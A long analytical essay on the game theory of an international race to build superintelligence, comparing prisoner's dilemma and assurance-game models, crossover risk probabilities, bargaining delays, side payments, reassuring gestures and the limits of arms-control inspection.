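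A state that avoided both dangers would face a concentration of power at home. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, an agency or a few officials, would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the police as well as foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

They call the resulting game a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, and give it these payoffs:

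| Trust dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The version above swaps the payoffs for the two mixed outcomes in the printed table, which gives 2 to the state that restrains alone and 0 to the state that races alone. With the printed numbers, restraint would be best whatever the rival did, but the surrounding text describes a game in which a state prefers to race if its rival races. With the swapped payoffs, temptation is −8 and exposure is 1, so the required confidence is only 1/9, or about 11%.

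Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could make restraint a state's best choice while its rival races, because none could outweigh a threat to the state's survival. If they are right, a payment large enough to cover that whole risk is also unrealistic. But they think inspection need not be perfect, because a state only needs enough confidence that its rival is holding back, and the worse a race would be, the less confidence it needs.

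This relationship does not hold in every assurance game, because the required confidence depends on temptation and exposure rather than on the value of cooperation itself. It holds when danger works as it does in the RAND model, where a larger c makes a mutual race worse and racing alone less tempting but leaves exposure unchanged.

Inspection may need to provide far more confidence than the 11% in the table. Katzke and Futerman also describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. The government considers losing control and being at China's mercy equally bad, so it builds, accepting a 10% chance of disaster instead of a 20% one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build superintelligence, even though the example gives no weight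 to the benefits of winning.

Others state the argument more absolutely. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a technology that would kill everyone and concludes that a country that understood this would have no incentive to rush ahead. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, writes that no country has an interest in building AI that "could wipe out humanity". The difference between "would" and "could" matters because nobody gains by building a machine that is certain to kill them, but governments do sometimes accept a small chance of disaster for a large prize.

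### The probability at which the game changes

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how large that chance has to be. Let W be a state's payoff from winning the race with a system it controls, and −W its payoff from losing to a rival that controls its system. Let q be the probability that the winner loses control, and D the payoff if that happens, a large negative number. If neither state builds superintelligence, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

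These assumptions give the four payoffs:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − q|D|
- P = −q|D|
- S = −(1 − q)W − q|D|

In a mutual race, the equal chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves only the risk of catastrophe. Since R is 0, temptation equals T, and it disappears when q|D| is at least (1 − q)W. Solving for q gives the crossover probability:

**q\* = W / (W + |D|)**

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

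How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the crossover, because a state cannot lose to a rival that is not racing. Ash's fear that the other side will secretly build a system and win is about exposure. It gives a state good reason to demand inspections, but it cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

In this model exposure is (1 − q)W, and the required confidence works out as (1 − q)W / (q\|D\|). Here is how these change with the risk when catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, with W set to 1:

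| Chance of catastrophe | Temptation | Exposure | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 | no level is enough |
| 10% | 0 | 0.9 | 100% |
| 15% | −0.5 | 0.85 | 63% |
| 20% | −1 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 50% | −4 | 0.5 | 11% |

So Katzke and Futerman's claim about imperfect inspection holds only for a government well above the crossover. Just past it, at 11%, a government no longer wants to race alone, but it still needs to be about 90% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

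The model also allows deadlock if losing is less bad than winning is good. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −4 and catastrophe −90. The crossover is still 10%, but both states prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint when the chance of catastrophe is below about 3%. A reader commenting on the post suggests that losing could be less bad than winning is good because the losing country would probably survive and might share many of the winner's values.

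Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar sequence in a model where racing carries a fixed 15% risk of catastrophe and the harm from catastrophe varies. Each state either races or "pauses", which in their formulas means developing more slowly with full precautions, so a pausing state can still win. They score a safe win as 1 and, when the winner takes everything, a safe loss as 0. If two equally capable states are fairly sure what the technology requires, neither is tempted to race against a pausing rival once the harm exceeds about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each would pause even if its rival raced. Between those figures, the states are in an assurance game, which the paper calls Trust. When one state is ahead, the thresholds differ for leader and follower.

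Uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier in the model. Doubling the uncertainty parameter lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. This is a problem for the breakout argument, which depends on a sprint being decisive.

### What could move the crossover

A government may value winning much more than in these examples. The same reader who raised the loser's survival points out that a winner could shape the entire long-term future according to its own values, which might be as good as catastrophe would be bad. Superintelligence might also let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author replies that few government decision-makers are thinking about longer lives. The reader expects them to start around the time they start thinking about extinction.

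If W equals |D|, the crossover is 50%, and if W is twice |D|, it is 67%. This bears on Aschenbrenner's point about governments that take AI seriously. If a government comes to see both the prize and the catastrophe as twice as large, the crossover does not move, because it depends only on their ratio. A better understanding of AI makes a government more willing to restrain itself only if it raises the estimated chance of catastrophe, or raises the estimated harm from catastrophe proportionally more than the estimated value of winning.

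The crossover also depends on how dangerous it is to race alone. Much of Katzke and Futerman's case concerns the danger of a close contest, in which each side neglects safety to stay ahead. This shows that a mutual race would be bad, but a mutual race is also bad in a prisoner's dilemma. A state whose rival has stopped could take more time over safety, which would lower its risk and make racing alone more tempting.

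Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the risk of catastrophe is 8% if one state races alone and 25% if both race. If winning is worth 1, racing alone is worth 0.2, mutual restraint 0, restraining alone −1.64 and a mutual race −2.25. These payoffs make a game of chicken, so reassuring a government that its rival will hold back would make it more likely to race.

The danger of war fits the trust dilemma better, since a state racing alone might provoke an attack from the rival it leaves behind. The danger of concentrated power is less clearly a reason for restraint, because the officials who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves. It also matters less to a government that is not trying to preserve liberal democracy.

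The models so far assume that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that lost the race might still build its own system. This would change the game, as the August post's author notes in a reply to readers. The crossover does not move, because it concerns a state whose rival is not building anything. But when the rival is building, a state that joins the race now adds a second source of danger, so it has less to gain by joining.

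If the loser's system is as dangerous as the winner's, and the two risks are independent, exposure becomes (1 − q)(W − q|D|). With catastrophe again nine times as bad as winning is good, exposure turns negative once q passes 1/9. A state is then tempted to race if the risk is below 10%, needs reassurance if it is between 10% and about 11%, and prefers restraint whatever its rival does if it is higher. If the loser's system is half as dangerous, the range in which a state needs reassurance runs from 10% to about 22%. An assurance game therefore requires a danger large enough to deter a state from building alone, but small enough that it would still rather add a second system than lose.

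A state that restrains its AI development also gives up money and military capabilities it might have gained before anyone reached superintelligence. In the August post, restraint involves no such loss, because "nothing happens" if neither side builds. The RAND paper cites estimates of the economic gains from AI as high as $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, although an agreement limited to the most dangerous systems would forgo only part of that.

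Let G be what a state racing alone gains in the meantime, whether or not catastrophe follows. The crossover then rises to (W + G)/(W + |D|). In the example with a crossover of 10%, interim gains worth a fifth of the final prize raise it to 12%, and gains worth as much as the prize raise it to 20%. A government not tempted by supremacy could therefore still need compensation for lost growth. Negotiators can reduce the temptation of interim gains by not restricting the more profitable and less dangerous systems.

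### Risk that builds up over time

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes competition worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because Oye and Martin treat it as a remedy and it helps cooperation in the other RAND model when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Conditions for cooperation emerge only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

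A calculation separate from Root's model shows how accumulated risk can change the game. Suppose racing carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, and winning takes six years. The annual risk is far below the 10% crossover, but the six-year total is 11.4%, slightly above it. A government that considers the risk over the whole race will prefer not to start if its rival does not.

After five years without disaster, though, the same government faces only one more year of 2% risk before it wins the prize, so it is tempted to finish even if its rival stops. Risks of this kind are therefore a better reason for agreeing early than for stopping late. The danger of losing control, however, would probably be concentrated near the end, which would weaken the temptation to finish. Misuse and proliferation might also continue after somebody had won, in which case finishing the race would not end the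 danger.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of two firms that can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. Of racing and holding back, only racing is stable in these equilibria if the risk is low, both are stable if it is intermediate, and only holding back is stable if it is high.

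Faster progress in safety research and greater patience also favour holding back. The paper models firms that care about profit, not governments that fear for their survival, but suggests that the results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Unlike the simpler models, this one lets the firms respond to each other as they go. The danger depends on the most advanced system, so a leader that stops can limit it on its own, at least until its rival catches up.

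### What both cases require

Both camps need verification, either to support retaliation and payment or to give rivals confidence in each other. Abraham and her coauthors note that in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to do so, and they call for reliable ways to share information and verify commitments. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that a treaty in an assurance game would, strictly speaking, need no enforcement, since neither side would want to break it, but that verification and assurance would be the hard part.

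The two camps disagree about what inspectors could find. Ash thinks a state could build superintelligence in secret. Katzke and Futerman think that the data centres needed would be too large to hide, and that outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could add to what intelligence agencies see. Some of those methods might expose military secrets. But watching only what a developer releases would not be enough. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make holding back harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

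The real disagreement is over whether temptation is positive, meaning whether a government would build frontier AI even if perfect inspection showed that its rival had stopped. If it would, reassurance would not make it stop, because it would learn only that it had no competition.

Two governments can also agree about the risk and still fall on opposite sides of this line. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, but the first considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, and the second only four times. Their crossovers are then 10% and 20%, respectively. The first government needs reassurance about the second, but an honest inspector can't provide it until a payment or penalty has removed the second government's wish to race.

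## The objection that every agreement needs both remedies

Several theorists reject the assumption, which underlies the dispute over AI, that a rivalry is either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In their view, almost any agreement requires states to settle terms, share the gains and guard against cheating, so a government that identifies the game and applies the matching remedy will have dealt with only part of the problem.

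### Bargaining first, then enforcement

Fearon developed this objection most fully in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. States that all want a treaty will rank its possible forms differently. For example, an arms limit might freeze two arsenals at their current size or cut both to the same number, and the state with more weapons will prefer the freeze. The two states have to agree on a form before either can break the agreement. Nearly every attempt at cooperation therefore starts with a bargaining problem, which resembles a coordination game, and most then run into an enforcement problem, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon treats these problems as two stages of the same issue, whereas Stein and Snidal had assigned them to different issues.

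A two-by-two game cannot capture the first stage. It gives each state two possible actions, and so four outcomes, while negotiators usually have many possible deals to choose from. They make offers and counteroffers or wait for the other side to give way, and they can bluff because neither side knows the least the other would accept. A two-by-two game also requires the analyst to decide in advance what counts as restraint, which is often what the negotiators are arguing about.

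Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals, and each state prefers a different one. Both go without the benefits of cooperation until one accepts the other's preferred deal. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under that deal. A state that cheats gains until the other detects it, after which neither cooperates again.

Suppose both governments come to care more about the future. In the second stage this helps, as it does in any repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the first stage it hurts. The better deal is worth more to a government that values the years in which it will enjoy it, and a year's delay matters less, so both states hold out for longer. If they do not settle at once, the average wait is

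**expected delay = d / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)]**

Here r is the yearly discount rate, which is low for a patient government, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement. d is the difference between the two deals, on a scale where the benefit the states are dividing is worth 1 a year.

In Fearon's example, d is 1, each state loses 5 a year, and the discount rate r is 10%. The average wait is one year, and the chance of a settlement within a year is about 63%. At a discount rate of 5%, the average wait doubles to two years and the chance of a settlement within a year falls to 39%. At 1%, the states wait ten years on average for a treaty they could easily enforce.

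When each state knows only its own losses, the one that loses less without an agreement holds out longer and tends to get its preferred deal. A government that badly wants others to forgo AI therefore bargains over the terms from a weak position. Adding more states can help, because the others may make a deal without a state that holds out. That threat works poorly against a state whose participation is essential, as the leader's and the follower's would be in an agreement on frontier AI.

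The result depends on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If states can propose any compromise and know each other's losses, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If they do not know each other's losses, delay can return because a state can hold out to show that it can bear its losses, but theory gives no single answer. Fearon therefore predicts that patience will sometimes, but not always, produce a stalemate.

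His main historical case is the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union expected to face each other for a long time, so if their arms race was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they had good reason to improve verification and stop racing. Verification was a problem because the Soviets refused on-site inspections, which they expected the Americans to use for spying. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied this, Nikita Khrushchev replied that nobody can stop a mouse from going for the cheese.

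Fearon thinks the terms mattered more, even in the 1950s. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued for waiting until the Soviet Union gave in. He wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". In the early 1960s reconnaissance satellites made it possible to monitor missiles without inspectors on the ground. After that, the main obstacle in the talks that produced the first strategic arms agreements in 1972 was disagreement over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

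Another scholar, Matthew Evangelista, read the 1950s record as deadlock, since most American officials seemed to prefer an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. Deadlock is hard to distinguish from holding out for better terms, because in both cases a state rejects the terms offered. The difference matters to anyone considering a payment, because a large enough payment could end a deadlock, while a state that is holding out may treat the first offer as proof that waiting works.

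Fearon acknowledges, against his own side of the argument, that negotiators' preoccupation with terms does not show that enforcement is easy. States rarely bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse, so the negotiations historians study are mostly ones in which cheating already looked manageable.

Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, had already objected to both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Scholars had used these games to argue that much international conflict comes from the lack of a world government rather than from aggressive intentions, but Wagner called them "usually inadequate models" of that problem. Wagner thought scholars needed a better account of how states enforce agreements without a central authority. Such an account would also help to explain why states cooperate more easily in some areas than in others,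 which sorting issues by game was meant to explain.

### How one rivalry can be both games

Repeated play shows why the two diagnoses can both be right. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which R is 3, T is 4, P is 2 and S is 1. After each round there is a 60% chance of another. Each player either always races or uses a "trigger" strategy, restraining until the other side races and then racing for good.

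With a 60% chance of continuing, the game lasts 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, rounds on average, of which 1.5 come after the first. The totals are:

- Both use the trigger: 3 × 2.5 = 7.5
- Always racing against a trigger: 4 + 2 × 1.5 = 7
- Both always race: 2 × 2.5 = 5
- Using the trigger against a player who always races: 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4

As in the four-year agreement described earlier, the threat of retaliation has produced an assurance game. Temptation is −0.5 and exposure is 1, so the required confidence is 2/3. If the chance of another round rises to 90%, the required confidence falls to 1/9. Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future dealings turns the problem of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma into that of the stag hunt, without solving it.

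Two analysts can correctly describe such a rivalry in different ways, depending on whether they assume retaliation. Over a single year, without retaliation, each state gains by cheating. Over the whole relationship, if cheating is expected to bring retaliation, each state needs to trust the other.

In this example, the conversion fails if the chance of another round is below one half, so it is least reliable for a technology such as AGI that could prevent further rounds.

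Allowing more than two strategies brings back the bargaining problem. Suppose the states agree that A may race in one round out of every four while B always restrains. A then averages 3.25 per round and B averages 2.5. B does worse than it would under equal restraint, but better than the 2 it would get from a permanent race, so a sufficiently patient B will accept the arrangement. An agreement that favours B by the same amount is just as stable. This is an instance of what game theorists call the folk theorem, which says that if the players are patient enough, threats of retaliation can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. A forum post, *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, argues that players who could enforce many different bargains may end up punishing each other because each is trying to enforce a different one.

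### Payments that divide the gains

In the matching argument, a side payment is a remedy for temptation. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay describe another use for it in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*. They build on the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people who can bargain freely over a harm will settle on the level that is best for them jointly, because whoever values the outcome more can pay the other. They point out that this requires a means of payment. Without one, states can still reach an agreement, but generally not the one that creates the most value.

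Suppose, for example, that an upstream state runs x factories on a river shared with a downstream state. The factories are worth 12x − x² to the upstream state, and their pollution does x² of damage to the downstream state. The joint gain is largest with three factories, which are worth 27 and do 9 of damage. The downstream state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and gets −20 if the talks fail.

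| | Weak upstream state (gets 11 if talks fail) | Strong upstream state (gets 32 if talks fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Factories without payments | 1 | 4 |
| Joint gain without payments | 10 | 16 |
| Factories with payments | 3 | 3 |
| Joint gain with payments | 18 | 18 |
| Who pays | Upstream pays 16 | Downstream pays 5 |

Without payments, the downstream state can only adjust the number of factories, so power determines the amount of pollution. With payments, both cases end with three factories, and power determines only who pays whom. Kennard and colleagues assume that states carry out whatever they agree to, so nobody in the model is tempted to cheat. The downstream state still pays for restraint in the right-hand column.

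In their real example, the payment went the other way. After the World Trade Organization ruled in 2008 that American cotton subsidies broke trade rules, the United States agreed to pay Brazil, whose exports the subsidies had hurt, $147 million a year in exchange for being able to keep them. Trade experts have criticized the deal, which illustrates that "efficient" in this model refers only to the gains of the two states negotiating.

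An assurance game can need the same kind of payment. Suppose two states would each keep to a limit on AI if they trusted the other to do so. Compared with a race, the limit is worth 10 to the first state and 1 to the second. The inspections that would create the trust cost 4. If the states split that cost equally, the second loses 1 by joining, so it refuses. A payment of between 1 and 8 from the first state to the second would leave neither worse off than in a race, and without it the inspections would not be funded.

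Kennard and colleagues show, however, that allowing payments can make agreement less likely when states do not know each other's fallback, meaning what the other would get if the talks failed. In the river example, suppose the downstream state knows only that the upstream state's fallback is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. Without payments, its best offer is to allow about 2.3 factories, which the upstream state accepts 75% of the time. With payments, its best offer is to allow three factories for a charge of 8, which the upstream state accepts only 63% of the time. Payments leave the downstream state better off on average, because the deals it gets are worth more to it, but they also raise the risk that it gets no deal.

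Shifts in power also limit what side payments can achieve. When one state is about to grow stronger, it can compensate the other in advance for the worse terms it will later face. Kennard and colleagues find that this preserves an efficient agreement if the shift is moderate. A larger shift exhausts what the rising state can pay and distorts the agreement, and a still larger one leads to war. Side payments would therefore be least able to help if AI threatened to change the balance of power as much as some of its advocates expect.

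### When states are unsure which game they are in

The argument so far assumes that both states know the payoffs. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, ask what happens if two states are slightly unsure whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In their model, the game depends on military technology. Each state gains by defecting against a cooperative rival if attacking has the advantage, but not if defending does. Each state has its own estimate of this balance, which may be slightly wrong. This differs from doubt about a rival's motives, because both states face the same game and neither is certain which one it is.

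Take the assurance game from earlier, in which the required confidence is 2/3. Let the balance be a number that is positive in an assurance game and negative or zero in a prisoner's dilemma. One state sees the balance exactly, and the other's reading is off by up to 1 in either direction. A state that reads below −1 is certain it faces a prisoner's dilemma, so it races.

A state whose reading is −0.7 thinks its rival's reading is equally likely to be anywhere from −1.7 to 0.3. There is a 35% chance that the rival's reading is below −1, in which case the rival will race. The state can therefore be at most 65% confident that its rival will hold back, which is slightly less than it needs to hold back itself, so it races too. The same reasoning leads every state with a reading below −2/3 to race. Once states expect that, those with readings below −1/3 also race, and then so do those with readings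 below 0.

The limit rises by 1/3 at each step without end. After 32 steps it reaches 10. A state with that reading still races, even though it is certain that the game is an assurance game, that its rival knows this, and of several further layers of such knowledge.

Suppose some states restrain, and consider the one with the lowest reading. Its rival's reading is as likely to be lower as higher, and if it is lower, the rival will race. So this state can be at most 50% confident that its rival will restrain. It needs to be 67% confident before it will restrain, so no state can be the first to do so.

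The argument that doubt spreads without limit fails if the required confidence is below 50%. Acharya and Ramsay give an example in which it is 1/3, and states with high enough readings do restrain. A small payment is therefore valuable in the assurance game, even though the matching argument implies it is unnecessary. A payment of 1 cuts the required confidence to 1/3, which takes both states out of the range in which doubt spreads without limit.

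Talking may not help. Each state wants its rival to show restraint whether or not it plans to do so itself, so it has reason to send a reassuring message either way. Acharya and Ramsay prove that neither state shows restraint when only one can speak, even if it can choose from many messages. When both can speak but each has only two messages, they prove the same result only for cases where restraint requires very high confidence, above 7/8 in their calculation. They do not prove a general result, and they leave open whether gestures that require a sacrifice would do better.

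The model fits AI in one respect, because the temptation to race alone depends on the crossover probability and on how dangerous the technology is, and two governments would estimate that danger from different evidence. But doubt spreads endlessly only if a government can never rule out the whole chain of suspicions about suspicions. A joint assessment could end the chain if each government knew the other had accepted it, while private briefings would not, even if they convinced each government separately.

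### What the distinction is still good for

A defender of the matching argument can accept most of this. Fearon himself allows that sorting problems by their structure "may be heuristically useful", and Oye presented the conditions that explain cooperation as "targets" too. On this view, the distinction is a way to find out which obstacle currently stands in the way:

| Obstacle | Question | What removes it |
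|---|---|---|
| Terms | Does the state prefer this deal to a continued race? | Different terms or a side payment |
| Temptation | Would it keep the deal if it were sure of its rival? | A side payment or enforcement |
| Doubt | Is it sure enough of its rival? | Assurance, or a payment that covers its exposure |

In Skyrms's game, the chance of another round can determine which remedy is needed. When that chance is 60%, a state that is 60% confident in its rival expects 6.1 from the trigger strategy and 6.2 from always racing. Raising its confidence to 67% would change its choice. If the chance of another round drops to 40%, temptation becomes positive, at 1/3, and the state does better by racing however confident it is. The payoffs in each round are the same in both cases, but the next unit of effort should go to inspectors in the first and to payments or penalties in the second.

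This reply works well when there is one obstacle. When there are two, removing only one produces no visible result, and a government may mistakenly conclude that it chose the wrong remedy. In Fearon's account of the 1950s, the superpowers had neither adequate monitoring nor terms that both would accept. Satellites provided the monitoring, but the superpowers then argued over the terms for years. The distinction between the two remedies is therefore more useful for choosing the next step than for predicting what a whole agreement will require.

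### Fearon on the AGI race

In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon questions how much a state would gain by winning the race. He argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to let its owner conquer or dominate a state that has nuclear weapons. He does not apply his bargaining model in the chapter.

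To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons near their targets. Economic growth would not change this. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade even though it has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population.

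If Fearon is right, the temptation to race alone and the exposure from restraining alone are both smaller than Aschenbrenner supposes, at least between nuclear-armed states. In the example where catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, halving the value of winning lowers the crossover probability from 10% to about 5%. However, Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security through their own agency, so his chapter does not address how bad a catastrophe would be.

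In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders expect of AGI matters more for stability than what it can do. A government that expects a decisive advantage will be tempted to race even if Fearon has shown that the advantage does not exist. Persuading it otherwise would reduce the temptation without a payment.

Fearon sees a common interest that could support an agreement. AGI might help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and the United States and China could both want to prevent that, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects monitoring to be much harder for AGI than for nuclear weapons, because the same research has enormous civilian benefits. His 1998 model implies that governments that expect monitoring to fail will not bargain seriously over terms, and that offering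 payment would not change this without a way to verify compliance.

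## How much assurance is enough, and what it costs

In an assurance game, a government can get the confidence it needs from its rival's gestures, which are evidence of what the rival wants, or from inspections, which show what it is doing. A gesture is convincing only if the rival gives something up to make it, and inspectors may learn more than a state can safely reveal.

### Gestures that only a trustworthy state would make

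*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) examines when states can overcome mistrust. As in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a state cannot tell whether its rival has the preferences of the assurance game, which make it trustworthy, or those of the prisoner's dilemma. Either kind of rival will promise to cooperate, so a promise doesn't help the state tell them apart. A risky act of restraint is stronger evidence of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy rival loses more by it. Both kinds expose themselves by restraining, but the untrustworthy one also gives up a chance to exploit its partner.

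A gesture therefore reassures if a trustworthy state would risk it and an untrustworthy state would not. In Kydd's model, the states meet twice, and the first meeting can serve as the gesture. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model in a laboratory with these payoffs for the second meeting:

| Payoff | Trustworthy player | Untrustworthy player |
|---|---|---|
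| R (both restrain) | $1 | $0.67 |
| T (races alone) | $0.67 | $1 |
| P (both race) | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| S (restrains alone) | $0 | $0 |

A trustworthy player's required confidence here is 1/2. If it met its partner only once and put the chance, t, that the partner was trustworthy at only 1/3, it would race. Now suppose there is also an earlier meeting, in which every payoff is multiplied by α.

An untrustworthy player who pretends to be trustworthy loses α/3 in the first meeting, whatever its partner does, but can then exploit a trustworthy partner in the second meeting and get $1 instead of $0.33. The average gain from this is 2t/3, so pretending loses money overall once α exceeds 2t.

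A trustworthy player who restrains in the first meeting gains α/3 if its partner is also trustworthy and loses α/3 if not. It also has a chance t of getting $1 instead of $0.33 in the second meeting, because two trustworthy players will have recognized each other. If t is below 1/2, the risk is worth taking as long as α is below 2t/(1 − 2t). The gesture therefore separates the two kinds of player when

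**2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t)**

With t at 1/3, the stakes of the first meeting have to be between two-thirds and twice those of the second. If they are lower, untrustworthy players will sometimes pretend to be trustworthy, and if they are higher, trustworthy players will not take the risk.

This range never disappears, which is why Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other however little trust they start with. But it shrinks quickly as t falls: with t at 1/10, the first stakes have to be between 20% and 25% of the second, and with t at 1/100, between 2% and about 2.04%. A government could choose a gesture of the right size only if it knew very precisely how suspicious its rival was.

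Kydd applied the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who set out in the late 1980s to convince Western governments that the Soviet Union was not a threat. In his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever other countries did. It would also withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and pull out assault landing and river-crossing units.

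The choice of units made the gesture more convincing. River-crossing troops are much more useful for invading than for defending, so an expansionist government would have given up more by withdrawing them. The Los Angeles Times analysis *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* estimated that Gorbachev was removing more than 40% of the Soviet tank divisions in the region but only about 10% of the troops.

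The Soviet Union could also bear the risk. A week later, a British minister told Parliament that the cuts would reduce the Warsaw Pact's advantage in tanks and artillery from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard, 1988). A sceptic could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, since an expansionist government that kept such a large advantage had not given up much. Such a government might also have wanted a pause to repair its economy, as the newspaper's headline suggests.

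Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that it is harder for a state to show that it is peaceful than that it is willing to fight. Most reassuring gestures are risky even for honest states, and observers often cannot tell which of a government's aims explains its behaviour. If a state is growing stronger, its good behaviour while others can still punish it is also weak evidence of what it will do later. If a follower in frontier AI offered to stop, the leader could reasonably suspect that the follower was giving up a race it expected to lose and would start again when its chances improved.

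### How people respond to gestures

Yoder and Haynes ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates. A computer paired them at random. Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The stakes of the first meeting ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. After the first meeting, players saw what their partners had done, guessed their partners' types for a $0.50 prize, and said how sure they were.

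The gestures worked as Kydd's model predicts. Trustworthy players made up less than 60% of those who showed restraint when the first stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. Players also became more trusting after seeing a partner take a larger risk. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second meeting when the stakes in the first had been intermediate.

But they cooperated much less than predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every pair of trustworthy players should have cooperated in the second meeting. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40%. With high initial trust, the highest rate was 54%. With low initial trust, 60–80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

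These figures overstate how suspicious individual players were, because a pair cooperated only if both partners showed restraint. If partners decided independently, a rate of 54% would mean that each player restrained about 73% of the time. Even so, many were too cautious. In situations where restraint earned more on average, given how other participants actually played, trustworthy players still raced in the first meeting 43% of the time. With high trust and first stakes of 0.6, for example, restraint earned an average of $0.91 over the two meetings, and racing earned $0.65.

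Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, after preliminary trials with low trust had produced far less of it than the model predicts. They acknowledge that foreign policymakers may reason better than students, but the students knew the exact payoffs and saw everything their partners did, and governments rarely have such complete information.

If real governments are anything like these players, a rival that doesn't respond to a gesture may still be trustworthy, so a government would be wrong to treat one rebuff as proof of bad intentions. It should also expect to need more than one gesture, or inspections as well.

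### Inspections that reveal too much

States could often save money by agreeing to have fewer arms, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they put its security at risk. An inspector checking that an army doesn't have one kind of missile may learn which kinds it does have and where it keeps them.

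A leak of this kind can cancel the benefit of inspection. In the first assurance game above, inspections that raised a state's confidence from 1/2 to 3/4 were enough to make it restrain. But suppose the same inspections also reveal the state's weaknesses to its rival, lowering the state's payoff from restraining alone from 0 to −2. Its exposure then doubles from 2 to 4, and the confidence it needs to restrain rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Its confidence of 3/4 is now too low, so it races.

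How much an inspection reveals depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied technologies with both civilian and military uses. Two features matter most: how easily an outsider can tell the military uses from the civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy rely on the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

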